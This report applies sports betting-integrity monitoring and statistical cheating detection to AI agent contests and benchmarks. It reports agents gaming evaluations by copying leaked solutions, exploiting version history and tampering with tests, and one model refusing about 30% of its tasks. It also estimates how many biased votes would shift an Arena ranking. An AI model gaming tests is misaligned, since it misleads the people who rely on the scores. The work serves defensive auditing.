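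The bookmaker first looks for a public explanation. The Malta Gaming Authority's *Guidance Paper on the Suspicious Betting Reporting Requirements* (2024), written for the bookmakers it licenses, treats betting as irregular if it departs from the usual pattern and as suspicious if public information can't explain it. If news of the injury were public, the bookmaker would not need to report the bets. Otherwise, it must report them to the authority within three days of first noticing the irregular betting.

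A monitor that tracks only odds can miss a fix. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026) describes a football match in which the main odds stayed stable while customers who rarely bet on corner kicks suddenly did so, staking similar amounts within short periods. Sportradar's detection system, which follows odds at more than 600 bookmakers and receives account-level data from hundreds of betting companies, flagged the pattern. Human analysts review every alert before anyone acts on it. Sportradar chose this example to advertise the system, but it shows why a monitor needs data on who is betting as well as on how the odds move.

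The next step is to ask other bookmakers. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), a trade body with more than 90 member companies, runs a shared platform for this. IBIA's *67 Suspicious Alerts Reported in Q3 2026* explains that when one member raises an alert, the others check their own data and IBIA's analysts review the case. If the betting still looks suspicious, IBIA sends a detailed report to the sport, regulators and police. Similar bets at ten bookmakers are harder to dismiss than unusual bets at one, which may come from a single eccentric customer.

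Malta's regulator runs a similar check. It passes an alert to its other licensed bookmakers without revealing who raised it. They must answer within a week, even if they found nothing. The regulator then looks for links between the replies, gives the case a risk rating and sends a report without personal data to the sport's governing body and the police. If investigators later need customers' names, the bookmaker must give them to the regulator without warning the customers.

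Many alerts end before that stage. Malta's regulator shared 49 alerts in the third quarter of 2025, according to iGaming Capital's *Football and tennis dominate suspicious betting cases*. The regulator decided that 27 needed no report, was still working on nine, and sent reports on the other 13 to sports bodies, which then had to decide whether anyone had done anything wrong.

### What IBIA and Sportradar count

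IBIA monitors more than 1.5 million events a year. Sportradar monitored more than a million in 2025, according to Sportradar's *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026). The table combines Sportradar's annual figures with those in IBIA's *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025*.

| | IBIA: alerts sent to authorities | Sportradar: suspicious matches |
|---|---|---|
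| All sports, 2024 | 232 | 1,128 |
| All sports, 2025 | 300 | 1,116 |
| Football, 2025 | 110 | 618 |
| Basketball, 2025 | 27 | 233 |
| Tennis, 2025 | 74 | 78 |
| Table tennis, 2025 | 34 | 65 |
| Cricket, 2025 | 6 | 59 |

Sportradar's and IBIA's totals moved in opposite directions in 2025. Their tennis counts were nearly equal, but Sportradar's count of football matches was more than five times IBIA's count of football alerts. The two monitors cover different competitions, receive different data and use different units, so neither total can be used as a count of fixed matches.

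IBIA's quarterly figures add up to 213 alerts for the first nine months of 2026, compared with 227 in the same period of 2025. IBIA's *Integrity Report* lists 70 for the first quarter, its *Q2 Integrity Report 2026* lists 76 for the second, and there were 67 in the third. Third-quarter alerts fell by 28% from the 93 that IBIA's *Integrity Report* lists for the same quarter of 2025. But 22 of those 93 concerned table tennis outside the international federation's competitions, so a quieter season in a few minor events could explain most of the fall.

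### Why alert counts do not measure corruption

More alerts can mean better monitoring. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) links the 29% rise in alerts in 2025 to wider coverage and better analysis. Sportradar found more than three times as many suspicious cricket matches in 2025 as in any earlier year. It attributes this partly to its improved system and partly to the growth of short-format competitions. Sportradar calls its figures "indicative" because it doesn't monitor every sport in the same way.

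A rate can also mislead, because adding clean matches lowers it even if fixers manipulate as many matches as before. Sportradar reports that suspicious matches fell from one in 608 in 2024 to one in 709 in 2025. Multiplying 608 and 709 by the counts of suspicious matches gives totals of about 686,000 and 791,000 matches. The number of suspicious matches barely changed, so the rate fell mainly because Sportradar included more matches.

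A low count is just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, the Malta Gaming Authority published a review of bookmakers and suppliers that had filed few or no suspicious betting reports. According to Walsh's (2026) summary in *MGA Review*, the main finding was that many of them set low stake limits and offered a cautious range of bets. Some had dropped events such as certain youth competitions. A fixer who wants to stake $20,000 would need 400 bets at a bookmaker with a $50 limit and would probably go elsewhere, so that bookmaker could have excellent controls and still have nothing to report.

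The review also found less reassuring causes. Several companies relied on outside monitors and investigated only when one sent an alert, so they were less likely to notice anything the monitor missed. Others saw suspicious bets mainly under foreign licences and didn't realize they also had to report related activity in Malta to the authorities there. Some written procedures didn't name who was responsible for reporting. The review relied on documents and meetings with the companies, so it could examine their controls but not count the fixed events they had missed.

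An agent contest that announces "no alerts" has the same problem. The hosting company should publish how many runs it monitored, which checks it made, how many alerts it received and what happened to each. It should also count related reports together. iGaming Capital's *Football dominates suspicious betting cases* notes that one event in Malta may trigger several reports.

### How much a betting pattern can prove

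The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals from sports bodies' decisions, considered this question in a case about the Albanian football club Skënderbeu. UEFA, European football's governing body, had excluded the club from the 2016–17 Champions League, relying largely on reports from Sportradar's detection system. The court upheld the exclusion in 2016. It applied the standard of "comfortable satisfaction", which requires more proof than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

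The arbitrators accepted the betting reports as valuable evidence but did not treat unusual odds alone as enough. They also considered the analysts' explanation of the numbers and other supporting evidence. The tennis hearing officer in Majd Affi's case was similarly cautious about relying on bets and timings without a sound recording.

UEFA first kept Skënderbeu out of one season's competition, then banned the club for ten years after a disciplinary case. The court upheld the ban in 2019. An agent contest could also act in two stages, delaying a certificate while someone investigates an alert and imposing a penalty only after a full hearing.

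The monitors' published successes don't show how accurate their alerts are. Cases announced in 2025 relied on IBIA data to prove that 54 matches were corrupt, and led to sanctions against 24 players, teams and officials, including six tennis umpires. Dividing those 54 matches by that year's 300 alerts doesn't give a success rate, because proving a case can take years and many of the 54 may have come from earlier alerts. Investigators may also fail to prove a real fix that an alert correctly flagged.

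Sportradar reports that matches identified with AI rose from 436 to 682 and calls this a sign of "enhanced precision". In statistics, precision is the share of flagged matches that were actually fixed, and we can't tell from the number of flags alone whether that share rose or fell. An outside evaluator could insert simulated fixes into old betting data without telling the analysts which matches were altered, then count how many fixes they caught and how many ordinary matches they flagged. A contest can test its own monitoring this way before the first scored run.

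### When the monitor also sells to bookmakers

Sportradar sells data to bookmakers and integrity services to sports. FIFA, football's world governing body, has used Sportradar's monitoring since an agreement in February 2017, according to FIFA's *Betting Fraud Detection System*. Selling both data and monitoring gives Sportradar access to information that a separate monitor might struggle to get. But it also gives the company a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass a bookmaker that buys its data or a league that supplies it.

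In April 2026, two investment firms, Muddy Waters and Callisto Research, accused Sportradar of also serving illegal gambling operators. SBC News' *Sportradar shares slump after short seller allegations* (2026) reports that Muddy Waters sent people to a trade fair posing as a new betting company for Asian markets, most of which prohibit online sports betting. Muddy Waters claimed that no salesperson turned them away. Callisto alleged that 30–40% of Sportradar's revenue could come from unlicensed markets.

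Both firms had bet that Sportradar's shares would fall, and by the afternoon of April 22 they were down 22.75%. In its *Statement Regarding Short Seller Reports* (2026), Sportradar replied that the reports contained factual errors and that it "works exclusively with licensed operators". Front Office Sports' *Sportradar Refutes Claims That It Works With Illegal Gambling Companies* (2026) reports that the company says it checks customers' ownership and sanctions lists. It also quotes a person close to Callisto who thought questions about markets with unclear laws remained unanswered.

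The accusers' profits and Sportradar's sales are at stake, so there is reason to check what each claims. Even if every allegation is false, Sportradar has customers on both sides of its integrity work.

IBIA has a different conflict because its members are bookmakers. They usually want to catch fixers, who take their money, but have less reason to publicize their own weak controls. IBIA also calls itself "the global voice for the regulated betting industry", so it benefits when regulated betting looks safe. Sending its reports to outside bodies that can investigate helps protect against these conflicts. IBIA also says its partners now trigger about 40% of cases, so its members aren't the only ones who can start one.

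A contest's monitor needs similar protection. The hosting company could pay the monitor the same fee however many alerts it raises, require it to disclose any work for entrants, and have it send every alert to the outside custodian as well. The company would then know that the custodian could see any alerts it ignored.

### Bets on AI rankings and releases

Some AI contests already have betting markets. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* shows $5 million in trading by 7,380 traders before the market settled. The bet paid out on the company whose model ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on June 30, 2026. The unrounded Arena score would break a tie in rank, and alphabetical order of company names would break any remaining tie.

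The market used the ranking without style control, so it could resolve in favor of a model like Meta's experimental Maverick even if that model ranked lower on the style-controlled list. It also relied on a single reading, as Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts did before August 2026, so a brief change in the ranking at noon would count even if Arena reversed it an hour later.

Three groups may be able to profit in such a market from what they know or can influence. Arena's staff can see unpublished scores and know when Arena will add a model or change its method. Staff at AI companies know their own release dates and the private test results Arena sends them. Voters know less, but they can try to change the score.

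Under the rating formula used earlier, a model that already has 20,000 votes and wins about half of them would need roughly 58 extra votes, all in its favour, to rise by one point. Answers are anonymous, so voters trying to help the model would have to recognize its style. If it appeared in 5% of battles, they would need about 1,160 battles to meet it 58 times. This would be tedious but feasible for a small group, unless Arena detected and removed the votes. One point would matter only in a close race, but the unrounded score can decide a tie.

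Bets on release dates have already raised suspicion. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The Information also reported suspicions about bets on Google, and that more companies were making sure their bans on insider trading covered prediction markets.

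Those four accounts could have belonged to employees, friends of employees or people who followed public rumours. Choosing accounts because they won makes luck look like knowledge. A better check would cover every similar bet on AI releases, including losing ones, and compare the share that won with the prices bettors paid.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) applied this approach to all settled Polymarket markets from January 2021 to mid-March 2026. It defined a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 placed within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less, which implies a chance of winning of 35% or less. Of the 66,425 longshot bets across all markets, 14% won, compared with 52% of those in markets on military and defence events.

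No longshot cost more than 35 cents, so at fair prices at most 35% would win on average. The military longshots won much more often than that, but this doesn't prove that insiders placed the bets. Many people may have bet on the same few events, and those bets would win or lose together. Prices can also be wrong for everyone, as they were before Donald Trump's victory in 2024. The Collective considers the risk from insiders highest when a small group decides on behalf of an institution, because many staff may learn of the decision early. A model's release date fits that description better than a public vote.

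An Arena employee who bets on an unpublished score misuses confidential information, but the score may still be correct. The ranking comes into doubt only if someone changes votes, rules or publication times to win a bet. An investigator should therefore ask separately whether someone misused information and whether someone manipulated the ranking.

Malta's guidance covers both kinds of conduct and also applies its principles to bets on television talent shows and awards. It defines inside information as precise, unpublished information that a person has because of their position and that would probably change public expectations of the result. A private Arena score for an unreleased model could easily meet that definition. Under the guidance, panels that judge or give awards may need their own betting policies. The Collective notes that Nobel officials investigated bets placed hours before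 the announcement of the 2025 Peace Prize.

Rules can also restrict ownership of a betting company. *Prediction market roundup* (Rybaltowski, 2026) reports that the American football player Saquon Barkley gave up a stake in Polymarket to comply with new National Football League rules. A contest organizer's employee who held a similar stake would profit from more betting on the contest, regardless of who won.

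### An alert procedure for the invented contest

The hosting company could start by banning staff, contractors, task writers, reviewers, the custodian and the verifier from betting, asking someone else to bet, or passing on inside information. The ban would apply to the ranking, entrants' release dates and anything else whose price depends on unpublished results. Each entrant would accept the same rule for employees who know its scores. Everyone covered would also declare any stake in a company that takes such bets.

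The company then needs to write down its signals and thresholds. The numbers below are starting points, which it should adjust after a trial run. Two of the signals apply only if a contest has public voting or a betting market.

| Signal | Threshold for a required alert | Ordinary explanation to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Access to hidden tasks or answers | Any access by someone not on the approved list | An emergency repair or a backup program |
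| Changed verdicts | Any change without an entry in the correction log, or three in a day that help one entrant | A faulty answer key |
| Repeated runs | More than 10 of an entrant's 500 runs | A broken machine |
| Requests to a model | A difference of more than 1% between the harness's count and the provider's | Automatic retries |
| Public votes | 20 votes for one model in an hour from linked accounts | A class or office sharing an internet connection |
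| Betting prices | A move of 15 percentage points in an hour before publication | A public announcement or rumour |

Malta's regulator prefers not to set rigid thresholds because bookmakers might stop reporting cases that fall just below them, but the bookmakers asked for clearer guidance on what counts as suspicious. A contest can satisfy both concerns by requiring an alert above a threshold and allowing one below it, so that an employee who sees only two odd changes to verdicts can still report them. Compulsory alerts also prevent the company from dismissing an unusual pattern as unimportant after seeing the entrant's name.

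Alerts should go to a contact outside the company, such as a law firm or a university's research integrity office. The contact must not work for an entrant and should have a named deputy. The company's staff can help explain the data, but they should not be able to close an alert alone.

The outside contact could use the following deadlines, which borrow Malta's three days and one week:

1. Within a day, the contact acknowledges the alert and asks the custodian to preserve the relevant records.
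2. Within three days, the contact checks for an ordinary explanation and writes down the result.
3. If none is found, the company, the custodian and the model's provider have a week to check their own records and reply, including when they find nothing.
4. Within 30 days of the alert, the contact closes the case with reasons or sends it to the verifier.

The contact should secure the records before telling the suspected person or entrant about the alert, but should hear their answer before the verifier reaches any finding. If an open alert could change the top places, the company should delay the certificate or label the result provisional. Otherwise an entrant could use the certificate in its advertising for weeks before anyone corrected it. The company should not name the entrant publicly while the alert is open, because most alerts may have ordinary explanations.

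People who report a concern need protection too. The contact should accept anonymous reports and keep the names of those who report from the company and the entrants. Contracts should forbid retaliation and allow reports to the contact despite any confidentiality clause. The contest should penalize false accusations only when they are deliberate. The FrontierMath contractor's complaint might have been dealt with sooner if there had been a trusted private channel for it.

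Even if a reporter's name is kept secret, the company may guess who it was when only two people could have seen the changed verdict. The contact can reduce this risk by requesting a routine sample of records that includes the disputed one. In return for protection, staff should have a duty to report bribes and improper requests, as tennis officials do.

### Contests without a betting market

The comparison with sport fits Arena well because people bet on its ranking. Most agent contests have no betting market, so the hosting company has no odds to compare with expectations, and no bookmaker loses money when a result is false. Losing entrants have a reason to complain, but they usually can't see the winner's transcripts.

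An organizer could replace the expected price with a forecast based on an agent's earlier scores. This would help the organizer choose transcripts for review, but AI progress makes surprises common. OpenAI's first o3 score on FrontierMath was so far above other models' scores that it would have triggered an alert under any sensible forecast. Investigators would have had good reason to examine OpenAI's access to the problems, but a real improvement in the model would have triggered the same alert.

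Sportradar can also compare a match with hundreds of thousands of others. The invented contest has one final ranking and 40 entrants, many of them new, so its organizer has little history for judging what is normal. The records of access, repeated runs and corrections are more useful here, because an unapproved login needs an explanation however good the winning agent is.

Starting a betting market to obtain the missing signal would be a bad idea. One trader can move the price in a small market with little money, so the price is weak evidence, and the market would give staff and entrants a new reason to leak or change results. Even in a large market, the organizer may see only account names. Polymarket's accounts are pseudonymous, so Arena could spot a well-timed bet but not tell whether an employee had placed it. The organizer should therefore ask the market's operator in advance how to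 report a suspicious account and whether the operator will keep that account's records.

Where a market already exists, the organizer can at least avoid making sensitive changes just before it settles. If Arena had changed the text ranking's method on the morning of June 30, as it later did with its agent leaderboard, the change could have decided who won the bets. Arena could announce such changes a week ahead and make none in the last two days before a known settlement date, except to correct a serious error. It could also ask Polymarket to settle the market using the average ranking over several days.

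## Testing results for signs of manipulation

Alerts depend on someone noticing unusual activity, but investigators can also look for manipulation in the results themselves. They predict what honest results would look like, measure how far the real ones differ from that prediction, and try to rule out innocent causes, which is the hardest step. Studies of Chicago schoolteachers and sumo wrestlers made a good case that people had cheated, while a study of college basketball found a real pattern that probably had an innocent cause.

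### Teachers who changed answers

The closest precedent for an agent contest comes from the Chicago public schools, where the people judged by the test scores also handled the answer sheets. After a yearly multiple-choice exam, school staff erased stray marks and darkened faint answers before sending the sheets to the central office. From 1996, low scores could put a school on probation. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for classes in which someone had tampered with the answers. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 in more than 40,000 classes, counting each year's classes separately.

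Their first indicator was a jump in scores that did not last. They ranked every class from 0 to 1 by how much its pupils gained this year, and again by how much the same pupils gained the next year. They then calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class ranked 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher produced the same jump and the pupils then made average progress, the class would get 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

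The second indicator combined four measures of unusual answer patterns. One was the least likely block of identical answers on consecutive questions, given the pupils' earlier and later scores. Another was how closely answers within the class agreed overall, and a third was whether that agreement was much stronger on some questions than on others. The last was whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

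Either indicator can have an innocent cause, but honest classes should rarely score high on both. If the two were unrelated, 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of class results would be in the top 5% on both. In Chicago, about 1.3% were. Jacob and Levitt made a more careful estimate by predicting how many honest classes would look suspicious on both indicators. They based the prediction on classes with only moderately odd answers, because few of those classes had probably cheated. The actual share exceeded the prediction by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on any one test, depending on the cutoffs. Between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes appeared to have cheated on at least one of the year's four tests.

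This estimate assumes that the two indicators are related in the same way among honest classes with very odd answers as among those with moderately odd ones. Nobody can observe that directly, so the researchers tested the method indirectly. They shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and found no sign of cheating. They also simulated cheating by altering real answer sheets. The method detected it only 4% of the time when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and less than 60% of the time when they corrected six for half the class. When they simulated a good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class, the method gave a false alarm 2% of the time. A class could therefore pass this test even if its teacher had cheated moderately.

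The best check came in spring 2002, when the school district let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the ordinary exam. They had sorted the classes into groups beforehand. The table shows each group's average gain in reading since 2001, except for the random group, whose figures combine reading and mathematics.

| Group, chosen before the retest | Gain on the ordinary exam | Gain on the retest |
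|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random classes | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Pupils may try less hard on a retest, and unusually high scores tend to fall when measured again. Both effects should also have lowered scores in the classes with large gains and ordinary answers, but those classes kept their gains in reading and lost only about 3 points in mathematics. The district used the retests, which added to the evidence from the statistical flag, to begin disciplinary action against several teachers, principals and other staff.

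Manipulation also seemed more common when teachers had more opportunity. Third-grade teachers could give the exam to their own pupils, while other teachers swapped classes. The method flagged classes tested by their own teacher about 50% more often, although third-grade classes may differ in other ways. This supports keeping entrants, and anyone who gains from their success, away from the scoring data.

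### Sumo wrestlers who needed one more win

A sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Most wins are worth about three places in the rankings, but the eighth is worth about 11, so a wrestler with seven wins going into the last day has much more to gain than an opponent who already has eight. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) examined about 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. It found that 12.2% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight, whereas each share would be 19.6% if all wrestlers were equally good and all bouts honest. Wrestlers who needed to win their last bout to reach eight did so about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

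The wrestlers might have won their crucial bouts by trying harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for results that effort would not explain. When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had won the crucial bout did about 8 points worse than expected, as if repaying a favour. By the meeting after that, results were back to normal. The advantage in crucial bouts disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of match-fixing, and when the opponent was competing for a prize and had a reason to win. Pairs of stables, the groups in which wrestlers live and train, seemed to exchange favours too.

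Three tournaments are a small sample, but these results are hard to explain by effort. They are still weak evidence against any one wrestler. Suppose honest last-day bouts are even and fixing explains all the extra wins. Of 100 last-day bouts in which one wrestler needs the win, 50 are fixed and the other 50 split evenly, so he wins 75, 25 of them honestly. A sports body that punished all 75 winners would be wrong a third of the time.

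### Basketball's innocent explanation

Bookmakers set a point spread for a basketball game. A bet on a team favoured by 12 points pays only if the team wins by more than 12. In point shaving, players take a bribe to win by less than the spread, so that gamblers who bet on the other team collect.

The economist Justin Wolfers (2006) studied 44,120 American college games. Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006) reports that favourites overall beat the spread 50.01% of the time, but teams favoured by 12 or more did so only 48.37% of the time. These strong favourites also won by slightly less than the spread more often than expected. Wolfers assumed that honest winning margins would fall evenly on either side of the spread. He concluded that players had shaved points in about 6% of games with a strong favourite, or roughly 500 games in 16 seasons.

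Bernhardt and Heston (2010, *Point Shaving in College Basketball*) looked for the same pattern in games where point shaving was unlikely. A fixer bets against the favourite, which tends to narrow the spread before the game, so they compared games whose spread had widened with the rest. The spread had widened in 4,350 games and had narrowed or stayed the same in 4,956 (University of Illinois, *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*), and the pattern was similar in both groups. They also found it in games on which Las Vegas bookmakers took no bets, using team ratings to estimate the expected margin.

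Their explanation is that a team with a small lead holds the ball near the end of a game, which makes it more likely to win but less likely to beat a large spread. A team far ahead has no need to slow down. Gregory (2018), in *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments?*, tested this idea with a model of teams that try only to win. He fitted the model to the first halves of real games and simulated the second halves. The simulated games contained no point shaving, but Wolfers's test still indicated it at a rate statistically indistinguishable from his original estimate.

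*A case study in sports law analytics* reviews eight years of follow-up studies and concludes that most refuted the claim of widespread fixing. Some of the evidence fits either explanation. For example, the pattern disappeared in the national tournament, where more people were watching but players also had a stronger reason to win. Wolfers had called his result "prima facie" evidence, meaning evidence that needs an answer.

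Players do sometimes shave points. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme* announced a case in which more than 39 players on more than 17 college teams had allegedly fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games. The fixers allegedly recruited players by text message and social media, offered bribes of usually $10,000 to $30,000 per game, and placed large bets. Rybaltowski (2026), in *Two ex-college hoops players sentenced in point shaving case*, reports that the first two players sentenced each received less than a year in prison. The alleged fixers generally chose players on underdogs, so a test limited to strong favourites would have missed most of the scheme.

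Before testing a suspected agent, an organizer can follow Bernhardt and Heston's approach and run the test on entries whose makers had no opportunity to cheat in the suspected way. If the test flags many of those entries too, something other than cheating is probably causing the pattern.

### Five tests for an agent contest

The table adapts this approach to agents. Each test needs different data and has its own innocent explanations.

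| Sign to look for | Data needed | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A score out of line with the same model's other results | Scores on similar benchmarks, with harness and settings | A better harness, more computing, or a model that suits the tasks |
| Identical rare errors in different entries | Every entry's outputs, and the model and harness it uses | A shared model or harness, or a misleading task |
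| Success without the steps a task requires | Full transcripts and the original task files | A valid shortcut, memory from training, or a file the harness supplied |
| A gain on public tasks but not on hidden ones | Results for each task, with hidden tasks chosen at random | Chance or a difference in difficulty |
| Scorer corrections that favour one entrant | The correction log, including refused requests | A fault that affected one output format, or an entrant that complained more often |

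For the first test, the hosting company in the invented contest could predict each agent's score from its model's results on another software benchmark. Suppose honest entries usually differ from the prediction by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the test flagged agents that scored at least 12 points above their predictions, it would flag a given honest entry less than 1% of the time, but it would have about a 28% chance of flagging at least one of 40 honest entries. It would also miss the change that matters most here, altering ten verdicts, because that moves a score by only 2 points, well within the normal variation.

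Shared errors are a more specific sign. Suppose each task has one particular rare mistake that 2% of agents make. Across 500 tasks, two unrelated agents would share such a mistake on about 0.2 tasks (500 × 0.02 × 0.02), so sharing ten would need an explanation. Both agents may use the same model, so the company should compare them with other pairs that share a model. It should also allow for the number of comparisons. Forty entries make 780 pairs, so a coincidence with a 1-in-1,000 chance for each pair will more likely than not appear in at least one.

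In contests with fixed answers, mistakes in the answer key are especially useful for detecting manipulation. An agent that repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers, when other good agents give the right ones, may have had access to the key. A single match proves little, because an agent may independently make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

For the fourth test, suppose the company had published 400 of its 500 tasks and hidden the other 100. An agent solves 80% of the public tasks and 70% of the hidden ones. The 10-point gap has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) = 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But if the other entries do 6 points worse on the hidden tasks, those tasks are probably harder. The remaining 4 points could easily be due to chance.

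The corrections test counts how many corrections helped each of the top two entrants. If each of ten corrections were equally likely to help either one, all ten would help the hosting company's customer in about 0.1% of contests, and eight or more would do so in about 5%. The company should also count the requests it refused, because an entrant that submits 50 complaints will probably receive more corrections than one that submits five.

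### Reading how agents passed

The third test has received the most attention in recent research because transcripts can show how an agent got its answer. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) collects several counts of cheating. In one study, 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) on the security benchmark Cybench relied on published solutions or tampered with the tests. In another, 18–25% of the passes by Claude Opus models on a software benchmark used solutions left in the project's version history.

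Such a pass may result from a fault in the task. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Poolside, found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to cheating through leaked version history or solutions on the web. Poolside removed the leaked history and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It then checked its runs with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating. The check is useful, but the company was reviewing its own scores.

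Reading a small sample is unlikely to be enough. If 3.4% of passes are invalid, someone who reads 20 passes at random has about a 50% chance of finding no invalid ones. NIST recommends AI tools for this reason. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST's own tool found. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on one science benchmark, an AI auditor found 83.3% of known flaws without full transcripts and 91.7% with them. The benefit was inconsistent on another benchmark, where only summaries were available.

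Transcripts can also explain a low score. The same paper describes how researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute audited 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had used the tool for submitting answers to refuse about 30% of its tasks. A reader who saw only the pass rate could have mistaken these refusals for inability.

An auditor also has to show that the agent used what it found. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), for example, compared what an agent saw in a project's version history with what it submitted. A match is much better evidence than the agent merely having opened the history, which programmers often do for ordinary reasons.

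### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard audit

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a research project that has collected 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) audited nine of HAL's benchmark setups for three kinds of leak. A model might have learned the answers in training, an agent might find them during a run, or the software might put them into the agent's instructions or the scorer's inputs.

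The auditors made 27 assessments and did not rate any leak as closed. That rating required complete evidence that the leak could not occur, and missing transcripts counted as unknown, so the lack of a "closed" rating does not show that a leak occurred. The auditors confirmed leaks in four setups, all of the third kind. Three were in current versions of the software and one was in an older version. A leak like this can make scores unreliable, but it isn't evidence that an entrant or HAL's organizers cheated.

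The judgments were hard to make. Two of the researchers worked separately and agreed on 90 of 117 detailed points, but on only four of nine decisions about whether a leak had occurred and what kind it was. They settled their differences afterwards. A contest should also have two people assess a suspicious case separately, because one reader's opinion may be less certain than it looks.

Yang and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that models are much better at locating bugs in SWE-bench Verified than in code outside the benchmark, which might mean the models memorized the answers. They paired each benchmark task with a similar bug fix from the same project and asked two models to name up to three files that needed changing. The models saw only a description of the bug and had no tools.

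Of the 199 pairs, 98 were dropped because at least one description already named a correct file, and one more because both tasks concerned the same bug. In the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 found a correct file in 71% of benchmark tasks and 61% of comparison tasks. The 95% interval for that 10-point gap is −3 to +23, where positive values mean a higher success rate on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points, with an interval of −7 to +21.

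This result is inconclusive. Both gaps are in the direction that memory would produce, but chance or clearer bug descriptions in the benchmark could also explain them. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many pairs. A similar result would not support an organizer's claim that its benchmark is clean or a critic's claim that it is contaminated.

In a second test, the models tried to reproduce important lines from the real fix. Yang and colleagues first compared their automatic scorer with human reviewers. The scorer missed both reproductions that the reviewers had identified in DeepSeek's answers and two of the three in GPT-4.1's. Its only two flags for DeepSeek were wrong. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about whether the models remembered the fixes.

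### How often a flag is wrong

When few entrants cheat, many of the entries that even a good test flags may be honest. Suppose that 2 of the invented contest's 40 entries are manipulated and a test detects 80% of manipulated entries, or 1.6 on average. If it also flags 1% of the 38 honest entries, that adds an average of 0.38 false alarms, and the chance that a flagged entry is manipulated is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.38), or about 81%. If it instead flags 5% of honest entries, there are 1.9 false alarms on average, and the chance falls to about 46%.

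| Manipulated entries out of 40 | Honest entries flagged | Correct flags expected | False flags expected | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.6 | 0.38 | 81% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.39 | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.8 | 1.95 | 29% |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The organizer doesn't know which row describes its contest. Even if no entry was manipulated, a test with a 5% false-positive rate has an 87% chance of flagging at least one.

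Running all five tests makes false alarms more common. If each test independently flags 1% of honest entries, about 4.9% of honest entries will fail at least one, nearly the same as with a single test that has a 5% false alarm rate. Requiring an entry to fail two tests reduces false alarms but misses more manipulation. Suppose two independent tests each detect 80% of manipulated entries and flag 5% of honest ones. Both would flag 64% of the manipulated entries but only 0.25% of the honest ones, so if 5% of entries are manipulated, about 93% of double flags would be correct. In practice, an innocent cause such as an unusual harness may trigger both tests, which would make double false alarms more common than this.

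A detector's published accuracy may not carry over to a contest. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) used an AI judge to audit 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 53 transcripts from a science benchmark by hand. The judge found 29 of the 38 agents that had copied an answer from a source, and 29 of its 31 flags were correct.

But most of those 53 agents had copied. The judge also flagged 2 of the 12 (17%) that had worked out their answers honestly. At these rates, if only 50 of 1,000 passes in a contest were copied, the judge would correctly flag about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 158 of the other 950, so only about 19% of its flags would be correct. However, 12 honest transcripts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate of wrongful flags could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

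An organizer should therefore measure false alarms on its own kind of task, using runs it knows are honest. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 honest runs with no flags. It can also insert simulated cheating, as Jacob and Levitt did, to find out how much cheating the test misses.

### When a flag justifies an inquiry or a sanction

A flag justifies an inquiry if it passes a threshold that the organizer set before seeing the results. Even a 46% chance of manipulation is high enough, because an inquiry does little harm to an honest entrant if the organizer keeps it private. The investigator can follow the same steps as for an alert, then read the entry's transcripts and, if necessary, rerun the agent.

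A statistical flag alone doesn't justify a sanction. If 81% of flags are correct, about one in five flagged entrants would be innocent, and a public accusation could lose a company its customers. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* separates "unearned passes" from deliberate cheating by the agent. A finding of cheating requires direct evidence in the transcript that the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation or misrepresented its work, that it did so knowingly (unless the act was deceptive in itself), and that the act affected the score or was meant to.

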